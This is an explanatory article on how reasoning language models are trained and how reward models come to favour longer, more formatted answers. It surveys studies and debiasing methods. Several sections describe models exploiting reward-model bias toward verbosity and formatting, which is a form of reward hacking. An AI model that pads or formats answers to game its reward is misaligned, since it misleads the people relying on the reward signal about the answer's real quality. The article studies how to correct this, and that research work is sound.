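# Training reasoning language models to match human preferences about answer length and style

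## How reasoning models are trained and where length and style enter

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A reasoning language model is one trained to write out its working before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1 and published its weights, so anyone with enough hardware could run it. Other developers soon adopted the same kind of training.

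A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace while working on a problem, then a final answer addressed to the user. People have preferences about both. Someone who asks when a train leaves wants a time, but someone who asks for help with a contract may want several pages, in paragraphs rather than bullet points. Whoever pays for the model also wants the trace to be no longer than the problem requires. Training a model to satisfy these preferences is hard, largely because the usual training signals don't separate length and style from quality.

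### The reasoning trace and the final answer

In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models from human feedback, Nathan Lambert compares how two DeepSeek models responded to a request for a short poem about a goldfish. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, replied with a poem. DeepSeek-R1 wrote four paragraphs about imagery, movement, setting and rhyme before its poem. Tags around those paragraphs let software separate them from the poem.

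Anyone who runs DeepSeek-R1 can read the whole trace, but the large commercial providers show much less. OpenAI withholds the trace and provides a summary on request, according to its developer guide *Reasoning models*, and Google does the same with its Gemini models. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw trace, and many newer Claude models also return no summary by default. All three companies still charge for every token of the trace.

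Those charges can dominate the bill. In one example from the OpenAI guide, 1,024 of a response's 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, leaving 162 for the user to read. According to the guide, models usually generate between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a price of $50 per million output tokens, so a 20,000-token trace costs $1, while a 500-token answer costs 2.5 cents. Reasoning also makes users wait. Simon Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes OpenAI's warning that requests to o1 could take "anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes". Hiding the trace does little to reduce the cost or the wait. According to Anthropic's documentation, omitting the summary lets the answer start arriving sooner but saves no money, since the model still has to generate the trace.

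Preferences about the trace are therefore mostly about cost and waiting time, weighed against any accuracy gained from the extra reasoning. But somebody has to read the final answer. A 2,000-token answer costs ten cents at the same price, but it runs to roughly 1,500 words, which take several minutes to read. Preferences about the answer depend on whether it contains what the reader needs and how much effort it takes to find it.

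### The usual training stages

Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. They then turn it into a usable assistant, typically with some combination of three methods.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations is the simplest training method. Developers collect prompts with good responses, written by people or other models, and adjust the model's weights to make those responses more likely. The model imitates whole responses, so it picks up their length, layout and tone along with their content.

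Preference training uses comparisons between answers instead of examples to copy. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, divides into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions. They then collect preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one, and train a reward model to score answers in line with those labels. Finally, they use the reward model to score new answers from the language model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

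Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. Lambert, who helped coin the term, contrasts two prompts. A request to explain opportunity cost has no single correct response, so scoring it means judging clarity and completeness. A request for the sum of all primes below 20 has one correct answer, 77, so a few lines of code can extract the number from the response and return a reward of 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. For programming tasks, the checker runs the model's code against test cases. These checkers score only correctness, so a one-line solution and a forty-page solution to the primes problem earn the same reward if both end in 77.

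Developers vary the order of the training stages, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on the model, describes the effect of each stage. DeepSeek first applied RLVR directly to a pre-trained model, without demonstrations. The reward for this model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, gave equal weight to answering correctly and to putting the reasoning between the right tags. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses also grew steadily longer, although neither part of the reward directly rewarded length. The reasoning traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

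For DeepSeek-R1 itself, the company started again from the same pre-trained model and used four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable demonstrations.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.
3. More fine-tuning, on both reasoning and general writing.
4. Reinforcement learning that combined checkable rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The last stage raised the AIME score only slightly, from 78.1% to 79.8%, but raised the score on ArenaHard, a benchmark on which a language model judges answers to users' requests, from 75.6 to 92.3. The ArenaHard gain may overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek had labelled its preference pairs using ArenaHard's judging format, so the training rewarded something close to what the benchmark measures.

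### Fitting a reward model to preference pairs

A rater says which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer on its own. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model published in 1952, connects the two. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

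The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. As Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, only the difference between scores matters, so a single score means nothing on its own, and adding ten points to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

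Developers usually build a reward model by altering a language model to output a number instead of text. The model scores both answers in a pair, and the sigmoid function converts the difference into a probability that the rater would pick the answer they chose. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the loss −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all the pairs. When the chosen answer leads by one point, the loss is 0.31. When it trails by one point, the loss is 1.31 and the correction to the weights is larger, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly affect the weights most.

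This procedure does not record why a rater preferred an answer. *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book's course describes the reward as a single number that combines many different qualities. Suppose that raters picked the longer answer in 65% of pairs. Unless some other feature explains the pattern, a reward model that adds a little for length will predict their choices better than one that ignores it, so fitting will push the model to reward length. The raters may have liked the extra length or the extra information that came with it, and the labels alone do not show which. This is one way that length bias, the tendency to score longer answers higher than their quality warrants, enters training.

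### The GRPO advantage

After a reward model or a checker scores responses, the training algorithm makes some of them more likely. The raw score is a poor basis for selecting which ones, because an ordinary response to an easy prompt may score higher than an excellent response to a hard one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which developers widely used for RLHF, therefore trains a second model, often about as large as the language model itself, to predict the reward.

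Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the second model. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of responses, 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for DeepSeek-R1. The algorithm then compares each response with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If a model writes four responses to a mathematics problem, two correct with reward 1 and two wrong with reward 0, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of +1 for each correct response and −1 for each wrong one. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the basic version, every token of a response receives the same advantage,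 whether it belongs to the trace or to the final answer.

If only one of the four responses is correct, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The correct response then gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of GRPO, notes that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in such cases, and that the result depends on whether they use the population or sample standard deviation. The examples here use the population version. With the sample version, the advantages would be ±0.87 when two of the four responses are correct.

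Suppose one of the two correct responses in the first group has 300 tokens and the other has 6,000. Both get +1. The reward doesn't favor the shorter one, so a developer who wants to favor it has to change the rewards before the algorithm computes the advantages, for example with a length penalty. If the scores instead come from a reward model that favors longer answers, those answers tend to score above the group mean, and training makes them more likely.

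The training algorithm may also affect response length. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that PPO, as commonly used, can keep responses short because it applies a small penalty at each token for drifting from a reference model, and these penalties add up over a long response. GRPO handles the drift penalty differently. However, *OR Else* cites work on Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, which found that the optimisation in standard GRPO can favour longer responses.

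### Where a preference about length or style can enter

Demonstrations are the most direct way to influence a model's length and style. DeepSeek had human annotators rewrite traces from DeepSeek-R1-Zero in a more conversational style, used the results as examples for a language model that rewrote many more, and then had people check the output. DeepSeek describes the motive as mainly product-driven, since users found first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging, but acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. Small choices about demonstrations can also bring in a lot of formatting. DeepSeek chose some samples to keep responses to simple problems concise. In one, a response to "How much is 5+4?", the trace takes three sentences, while the final answer has bold headings, a numbered step and a boxed result.

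Preferences about length and style can enter preference pairs through the raters, their instructions, or the selection of pairs. DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to rate its helpfulness data and instructed it to consider whether answers were concise, defined as "clear and not verbose or excessive". DeepSeek also selected the 66,000 pairs so that chosen and rejected answers had comparable lengths across the whole dataset. This removes the simplest incentive for a reward model to score answers by length, but it does not balance headings, lists or tone.

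Developers can also write a preference into the reward. To stop DeepSeek-R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning trace that were in the target language. This slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek accepted that to make the traces more readable. A reward model's effect also depends on which text it scores. DeepSeek's helpfulness model scored only the final answer, so it could not directly penalize a rambling trace, while the safety model scored the trace and the answer together.

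Rewards can make answers longer even when nobody intends it. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) attribute the growth under RLHF to models exploiting the reward model's bias toward verbosity, and the growth under RLVR to models writing needlessly long reasoning for a marginally better chance of being right. Lambert views the growth under RLVR more favourably. He describes it as strongly correlated with better performance, whereas the longer answers of early RLHF brought only marginal gains. The two views are compatible if long traces help on hard problems and are wasted on easy ones. DeepSeek's report supports that reading, since DeepSeek-R1 spent fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones but still reasoned excessively about some simple questions.

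Users and developers can also give instructions about length and style after training has finished. OpenAI's help page on response length suggests requests such as "Write a 50-word summary", and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* supplies longer instructions for developers who find that GPT-6 Astra uses too many lists and tables. Such an instruction affects only one conversation and does not change the model's weights. Its effect depends on how well the model has learned to follow it.

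### Three aims that are easy to confuse

People who ask for a more concise model may want a shorter reasoning trace, a shorter answer, or an answer that is easier to read. Improving one of these does not necessarily improve the others.

In the 1,186-token response from OpenAI's guide, halving the reasoning trace would save 512 tokens, or 43% of the output, and could leave the answer unchanged. Halving the answer would save 81 tokens, about 7%, so the reason to do it would be to save the reader time. OpenAI gives developers separate settings for reasoning effort and for the level of detail in the answer, while Anthropic's effort setting scales the whole response, including the trace. A hard cap on output tokens is cruder still. The trace counts towards the cap, so a model can use up the allowance while reasoning and leave the user paying for a response with no answer.

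Readable answers sometimes need more words. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's final answers were very short because they gave only the result. When DeepSeek prepared its demonstrations, it had another model expand these answers into solutions that showed the key steps, which made them longer and easier to follow. Cutting definitions and connecting words shortens an answer but can make it harder to understand.

Measurements of length can also conflate the reasoning trace with the answer. Li and colleagues, for example, define length as the number of tokens in the complete response. When a reasoning model works on mathematics, most of those tokens are usually in the trace, so a method could cut the reported length by 40% without shortening the answer the user reads.

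## Raters' votes favour longer and more formatted answers, 2020–2024

In the public preference datasets that researchers have measured, longer answers usually win more often than shorter ones. They may win because they tell the reader more or only because they look thorough. How much researchers can learn about the reason from a dataset depends on how its developers collected the preferences.

### Four ways to collect preferences

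Many preference datasets consist of pairwise votes by paid raters. The developer can give these raters written instructions about length and check their work. But a vote does not include the rater's reason, so researchers can only look for patterns across thousands of votes.

Members of the public also vote on answers through the website Chatbot Arena, where they type their own prompts, read answers from two models and choose between them. Upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, provide similar data about rival answers to technical questions. These voters often care about the answer, but they may read it quickly and don't have to explain their choice.

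Raters can instead score single attributes. In *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 raters scored each answer on its own, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (the amount of detail). Helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness but only 0.26 with verbosity. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues used at least three raters per answer and had them score the two answers to each prompt one after the other. The correlation between helpfulness and verbosity fell to 0.06. The researchers take this as a sign that detail influenced the raters less, though the prompts and the models writing the answers had also changed.

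Attribute scores let a developer check whether raters found detailed answers more helpful. However, the verbosity score measures how much detail an answer had, not whether the reader wanted it. Raters also agreed less about verbosity than about helpfulness. In the final HelpSteer2 data, agreement was 0.55 for verbosity and 0.79 for helpfulness, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

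The cheapest way to judge answers is to have another language model do it. For the UltraFeedback dataset, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. A model can also judge many edited versions of the same answer, which makes it useful for experiments on length and style. But the results reflect the model's preferences, which only partly match people's.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared the chosen and rejected answers in several preference datasets. In the Chatbot Arena data, chosen answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160, a gap of 20%. The gap was 36% in results from AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers. In UltraFeedback it was only 13%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gap was smaller there because GPT-4 had to score helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following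 separately, which left less room for a general impression to affect the scores.

### How chat models grew longer

Researchers reported in 2020 that preference training made summaries longer. They reported the same for answers from OpenAI's question-answering model WebGPT in 2021 and from several chat models in 2023. Singhal, Xu and colleagues wrote in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that these researchers had largely dismissed the growth as a side effect of PPO.

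An appendix to Lambert's textbook, *Beyond "Just Style"*, gives an example from Tülu 3, a family of open models. Asked what RLHF is, a version trained only on demonstrations wrote four plain paragraphs. A version with further preference training wrote about twice as much, with numbered lists, bold labels, and separate sections on applications and challenges. The preference training used a form of DPO designed to control length. Lambert describes the two answers as containing similar information.

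Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from RLHF was due to longer answers. They trained reward models on three datasets: human votes on WebGPT's answers, Stack Exchange upvotes, and RLCD, a set of synthetic pairs in which a language model wrote one answer under instructions to be unhelpful. They then used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models against these reward models.

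To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide. The average reward within each band rises if PPO improves answers of a given length, but not if it only moves answers into longer bands that already had higher rewards. On WebGPT, the total reward rose by 0.82 but the average rise within bands was only about 0.02, so length accounted for 98% of the gain.

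| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average answer length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain explained by length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate over the starting model, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

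The 98% figure is uncertain because PPO lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few length bands contained answers from both before and after training. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept the lengths closer together. Length then explained 85% of the gain on WebGPT, 44% on Stack Exchange and 81% on RLCD. The Stack Exchange share may be lower because those answers were already close to the maximum length before PPO.

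The last row of the table comes from a second experiment, which replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|.

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 156-token answer gets a reward of 1 and a 78-token answer gets 0.5, regardless of content. Training on this formula produced nearly the same win rates as training on a reward model. The judges were language models simulating human preferences, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these may favour length themselves. Even so, the result shows that the learned reward models had little effect detectable in this evaluation beyond encouraging longer answers.

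The table also shows that a small imbalance in the votes can have a large effect. Longer answers won only 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, the lowest share of the three datasets, yet length dominated training more there than in the other two. Among answers to the same WebGPT prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs through training and found that the reward model's confidence stayed low on most of them. The pairs it ranked confidently tended to be those in which raters had preferred the longer answer. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually picked the longer answer. Length is easier to learn from noisy votes than quality is, so the reward model relied on length far more than the raters had.

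### Lists, bold text and emojis

Formatting can influence training in the same way. Zhang and colleagues measured its effect on judges using 200 pairs of answers for each format. They made each pair by taking an answer that used the format and removing it, so the two versions were otherwise identical. A judge with no preference about formatting would pick the formatted version about half the time.

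GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, the one with emojis in 86.8% and the one with a list in 75.8%. Open reward models varied more. FsfairX chose bold text in 95.5% of pairs but emojis in only 15%. ArmoRM, which scores several attributes separately, chose lists in 50.5% of pairs but bold text in 98%.

The evidence about people is weaker because Zhang and colleagues did not show them these edited pairs. In the Chatbot Arena votes, bold text and lists were more common in winning answers, while emojis and links were not. But the winning and losing answers also differed in content, so better answers may just have been more likely to contain lists.

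Very little data is enough to create this bias. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data with the formatted answers removed, and it preferred lists in 51% of test pairs. When they added pairs in which the answer with a list always won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same share of bold-text pairs raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

Language models trained against such reward models then used more bold text and lists. The effect was stronger with PPO and with repeated rounds of DPO, where the model keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score, than with a single round. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to formatting being much easier to change than content is to improve, since a model can add bold text to any answer.

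### Extra words or extra information

This evidence fits two explanations of why longer answers win. One is that reward models and hasty raters mistake length for quality. Singhal and colleagues lean towards this explanation, though they accept that longer answers may be more informative. The other is that longer answers win largely because they contain more information, which would make at least part of the preference legitimate.

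The fullest statement of the second view comes from Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They divide the quality of an answer into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer given the question, estimated using conditional entropy, and it tends to rise with length. On this account, length affects votes because longer answers usually contain more information, so adding words without information should not help.

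In one study, researchers gave GPT-4 different instructions and had it compare the resulting answers with its ordinary ones. Repeating an answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and these answers won less than half of their comparisons. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost. Detailed answers, written to cover more of the topic, beat the ordinary ones, while concise answers, written to cover less, lost. Human raters likewise preferred the detailed answers in 61.6% of comparisons and the concise ones in only 10.8%.

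These results are hard to explain by a simple preference for length, at least in GPT-4. But the theory is only partly falsifiable, because Hu and colleagues define desirability as the probability that a rater accepts an answer. When a long answer loses, they can almost always say that its desirability was low. Conditional entropy also does not measure usefulness, since an answer can contain much accurate information that the reader did not ask for.

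*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test with people. GPT-4o rewrote answers to increase one of five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness), then rewrote each result to reduce the same feature. Both versions had been rewritten, so any general effect of rewriting should largely cancel out. For length, the instruction was to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which in practice meant padding it.

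Four reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs on average, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The gap was similar for jargon, which the reward models chose in 47.5% of pairs and people in 20.9%. The reward models also chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. They chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. People were split roughly evenly on flattery, while three commercial language models acting as judges chose the flattering version 75–85% of the time.

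The sample was small, with 100 pairs per feature and three raters per pair, and only 89 of the length pairs produced a clear majority. The 33.7% figure therefore has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, though the whole range is below half. The raters also had to justify each choice in writing, so they probably read more carefully than a typical visitor to Chatbot Arena. The researchers themselves rated the pairs for vagueness.

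Settling the dispute requires an experiment that changes either length or information while holding the other steady, because the two usually increase together in ordinary answers. The length bands in *A Long Way to Go* don't separate them. If PPO taught a model to add a useful paragraph, the analysis would attribute the resulting reward to length.

Padding and repetition make an answer longer without adding information. GPT-4 rejected the repeated answers and people mostly rejected the padded ones, which supports the view that longer answers win because they are more informative. The reward models mostly accepted the padding, which supports the view that they treat length itself as a cue. Both views can be right about different judges, because people often vote for more informative answers and a reward model trained on those votes learns to favour length instead.

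In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues also selected the longest of eight answers from the starting model. On WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than those from the model trained on the length formula, but they won only 48% and 52% of comparisons, against 56% and 64% for the trained model. The simulated judges' choices therefore depended on more than length. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the trained model from rambling to reach its target length, and so pushed it towards more descriptive answers. When they removed the penalty, its win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

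The opposite experiment holds length steady and varies the information. Hu and colleagues came close to this by preparing reference answers in 200-word length bands and comparing each answer with a reference from its own band. With this matching, human raters' preference for the detailed answers fell from 61.6% to 56.0% and their preference for the concise ones rose from 10.8% to 29.6%, so the gap between the two roughly halved. The match was only rough, since a 60-word answer could still be compared with a 190-word reference.

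Neither experiment shows how people vote when rushed. Lambert suggests that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people judging them quickly, which would make padding more effective on a public website than in a paid study. Researchers could test this by giving people different amounts of time to read a short answer, a padded version and a version with more information, then checking what they had learned.

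### Newer evidence from ordinary votes

The difference in length between chosen and rejected answers varies by dataset. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) examined HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 answer pairs that Anthropic published in 2022. Chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. Oprea and Bâra describe the length bias as consistent but modest.

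These averages appear to include the earlier conversation, which is the same for both answers in a pair. Wang and colleagues reported that replies in HH-RLHF average only 311 characters. The 16-character difference is about 5% of a reply that long, rather than the 2% calculated with the shared text included. That is still well below the 20% gap in the Chatbot Arena data, possibly because HH-RLHF includes many attempts to obtain harmful answers, where a longer reply has no obvious advantage.

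Length can be useful to a reward model even when the average gap in length is small. When Oprea and Bâra gave their best reward model the length of each answer as an extra input, the share of pairs it ranked correctly rose from 72% to 75%. Adding a toxicity score helped more, raising the share to 78%.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 pairwise votes by more than 736 clinicians on 13 models' answers to medical questions. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria including harmlessness and accuracy. Preferred answers were systematically longer than rejected ones, but 49.6% of longer answers received a negative score for accuracy, compared with 24.1% of shorter ones.

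This does not show that length made the answers worse, because difficult cases may call for long answers and also produce more errors. Failures were indeed more common on longer case descriptions. A fairer comparison is between two answers to the same question. In about 5,200 such pairs with full ratings, clinicians rated the preferred answer more harmless in 54%, equally harmless in 42% and less harmless in 4%. Elhassan and colleagues emphasise the 46.0% of pairs in which the preferred answer scored no higher for harmlessness, but most of those were ties. The clinicians therefore seldom voted against their own safety ratings, but in many pairs something other than harmlessness must have decided the vote.

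Elhassan and colleagues also tested how well different features predicted the votes. Length, clarity and completeness together accounted for 51.6% of the combined explanatory strength, compared with 48.3% for accuracy and harmlessness. The researchers call the first group surface features, but the clinicians had rated clarity and completeness themselves, and completeness can matter to the patient, for example when an answer omits a necessary drug warning. Because the analysis groups length with completeness, it cannot show whether the clinicians were responding to the extra words or to the information in them.

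## Removing the length effect from reward models, 2023–2026

A reward model trained on votes tends to favour long answers more than the voters did. Since 2023, researchers have tried to remove this excess without losing whatever else the model learned from the votes. Some adjust the scores afterwards, while others change the model or its training data.

### Subtracting a length term

The simplest correction is a length penalty:

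corrected score = score − α × length.

The developer chooses α, the price of each extra character or token. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tested a price of 0.001 per character. At that price, the order of these two invented answers changes:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Length in characters | 1,800 | 900 |
| Length term | 1.8 | 0.9 |
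| Corrected score | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A's extra 900 characters lower its score by 0.9 points, turning its 0.5-point lead into a 0.4-point deficit. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its chance of winning drops from 62% to 40%. The penalty is the same whatever those characters contain. Ranking B first is probably right if the extra text repeats the opening paragraph, but wrong if it contains a warning about a drug interaction that B leaves out.

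The right penalty size also depends on the reward model. If another model scored the same answers 20 and 15, the same penalty would leave A far ahead. Across 33 reward models, Huang and colleagues found that the penalty reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length only from 0.29 to 0.21, and that it made some models favour short answers.

Their alternative estimates the length effect from the scores themselves. They fit a smooth curve of score against length to a large batch of answers, then subtract the curve's value at each answer's length. If answers of about 1,800 characters average 1.6 and those of about 900 average 0.9, A's corrected score is 0.4 and B's is 0.6. This brought the average correlation down to 0.02 without retraining. When Huang and colleagues used the corrected scores to choose pairs for DPO, Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was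 about 9.5 points higher than with the original scores.

### Training a separate part to absorb length

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two reward models together. The main one had 7 billion parameters and the other only 560 million. They gave the small model a higher learning rate and added noise to its input to blur the meaning of the text, which should push it towards simple cues such as length. Training fits the product of the two outputs to the raters' choices:

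combined score ∝ main score × small model's score.

When length alone explains a choice, the small model can account for it, so training pushes the main model less toward learning the same cue. The researchers then discard the small model and use only the main one for PPO.

With one starting model, ordinary PPO lengthened answers by 34%, and PPO with the corrected reward by 14%. Human raters gave the corrected version a 57% win rate over ordinary PPO, counting ties as half a win. But much of the length effect remained. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for one base model and only from 0.26 to 0.24 for another. The training does not directly penalise the main model for using length.

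Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, added such a penalty. Their reward model has two output layers, or heads, that read the same internal representation. One produces a quality score and the other a length score, and the sum of the two has to predict the raters' choices. An extra term in the loss separates them:

length loss = |correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length).

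This term is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. Another term pushes the weights of the two heads to be perpendicular, so that they draw on different features. After training, the developer discards the length head.

*ODIN* reduced the rank correlation between reward score and answer length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight students compared answers of similar length from models trained with *ODIN* and models trained with an ordinary reward plus a length penalty, and they preferred the answers from the *ODIN* models.

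The accuracy figures also show that some length effect remains. The quality head agreed with the raters in 82.4% of pairs where they had chosen the longer answer, but in only 45.4% where they had chosen the shorter one. Since the raters chose the longer answer 66% of the time, the quality head must have picked it in about 73% of pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model. A score can therefore have almost no correlation with length across a dataset and still tend to be higher for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

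### Changing the preference data

A developer can also select pairs so that chosen and rejected answers have similar lengths, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-R1. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) kept the original pairs and added new ones. The chosen answer was longer in about 60% of their 700,000 pairs.

The researchers built new training pairs by borrowing answers from other prompts. An answer written for the prompt is labeled better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed answers are labeled a tie. For example, a long answer about tax law, full of bold text, may have won its original comparison, but it loses to a plain answer about roses when the question is about pruning roses. A reward model that relies on length or bold text will get many of these pairs wrong. The rules produce 14 extra examples for each original pair, so the researchers sampled half of them and kept those that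 an ordinary reward model got wrong by a clear margin.

Accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. After DPO with the new reward model, answers averaged 1,723 characters instead of 2,416, and the unadjusted win rate on AlpacaEval still rose from 41.1% to 43.3%. DPO with an ODIN reward model produced even shorter answers, averaging 1,559 characters, but the win rate was only 37.1%.

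Developers can use this method without knowing which superficial features matter. Liu and colleagues planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in 10% of chosen answers, and their reward model relied on it less than an ordinary one did. However, the new pairs mostly teach the model to recognise an answer that fits the question. The original pairs, with their 60% imbalance, stay in the data, so training probably still rewards the model somewhat for preferring the longer of two relevant answers.

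### Causal regularisation and curved length effects

A correlation of zero rules out only a straight-line relationship. Scores that rise up to 300 words and then fall could have no correlation with length while depending heavily on it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use a stricter test that they derive from a causal model of how raters choose. They sort answers into bins by length and penalise any difference in how the scores are distributed between bins:

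loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × sum of the differences between all pairs of bins.

A larger λ enforces the match more strongly. In their experiments, this gave better win rates at a given length than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. They also tried applying the extra term separately to chosen and rejected answers. That version lets chosen answers be longer and score higher than rejected ones overall, as long as length doesn't affect the score within either group.

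Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, try to learn how length affects a reward model's scores. They first train an ordinary reward model without correcting its length bias. They then train a small network to predict that model's scores from length alone. Finally, they alternate between training the two models. The small network updates its prediction, and the reward model learns to fit the raters' choices while reducing the correlation between its scores and that prediction.

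The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. A penalty of a fixed amount per token would therefore lower the scores of long answers to offset a bonus they had never received. The table shows results for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B, using test data in which raters chose the longer answer in 58% of pairs. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

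| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, longer answer chosen | Accuracy, shorter answer chosen | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 63% |
| *ODIN* | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |

The curved correction reduced the reward model's preference for longer answers to roughly the raters' level. When the researchers used the corrected model to label pairs for DPO, answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%.

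Other recent methods extend the idea to formatting. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) replaces the exact length with a label for whether the chosen answer is longer, and treats format and flattery similarly. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a correction for length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, applied when the model scores an answer.

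### Should a good reward have no correlation with length?

Many of these methods aim for zero correlation between reward and length. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that the expected difference in true quality between two answers is zero, whatever their lengths. Under this assumption, any average advantage of long answers counts as bias, and the correction removes it.

Zhao and colleagues doubt this, even though their own method pushes the correlation towards zero. They point out that people often rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one, and that some users ask for detail. Human raters in experiments by Hu and colleagues strongly preferred detailed answers to concise ones, which supports their point. If raters were right to choose some of the longer answers, part of the fall in accuracy from 80.7% to 73.6% in the table is a loss of useful information. Zhao and colleagues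 interpret the fall as the model no longer relying on a shortcut.

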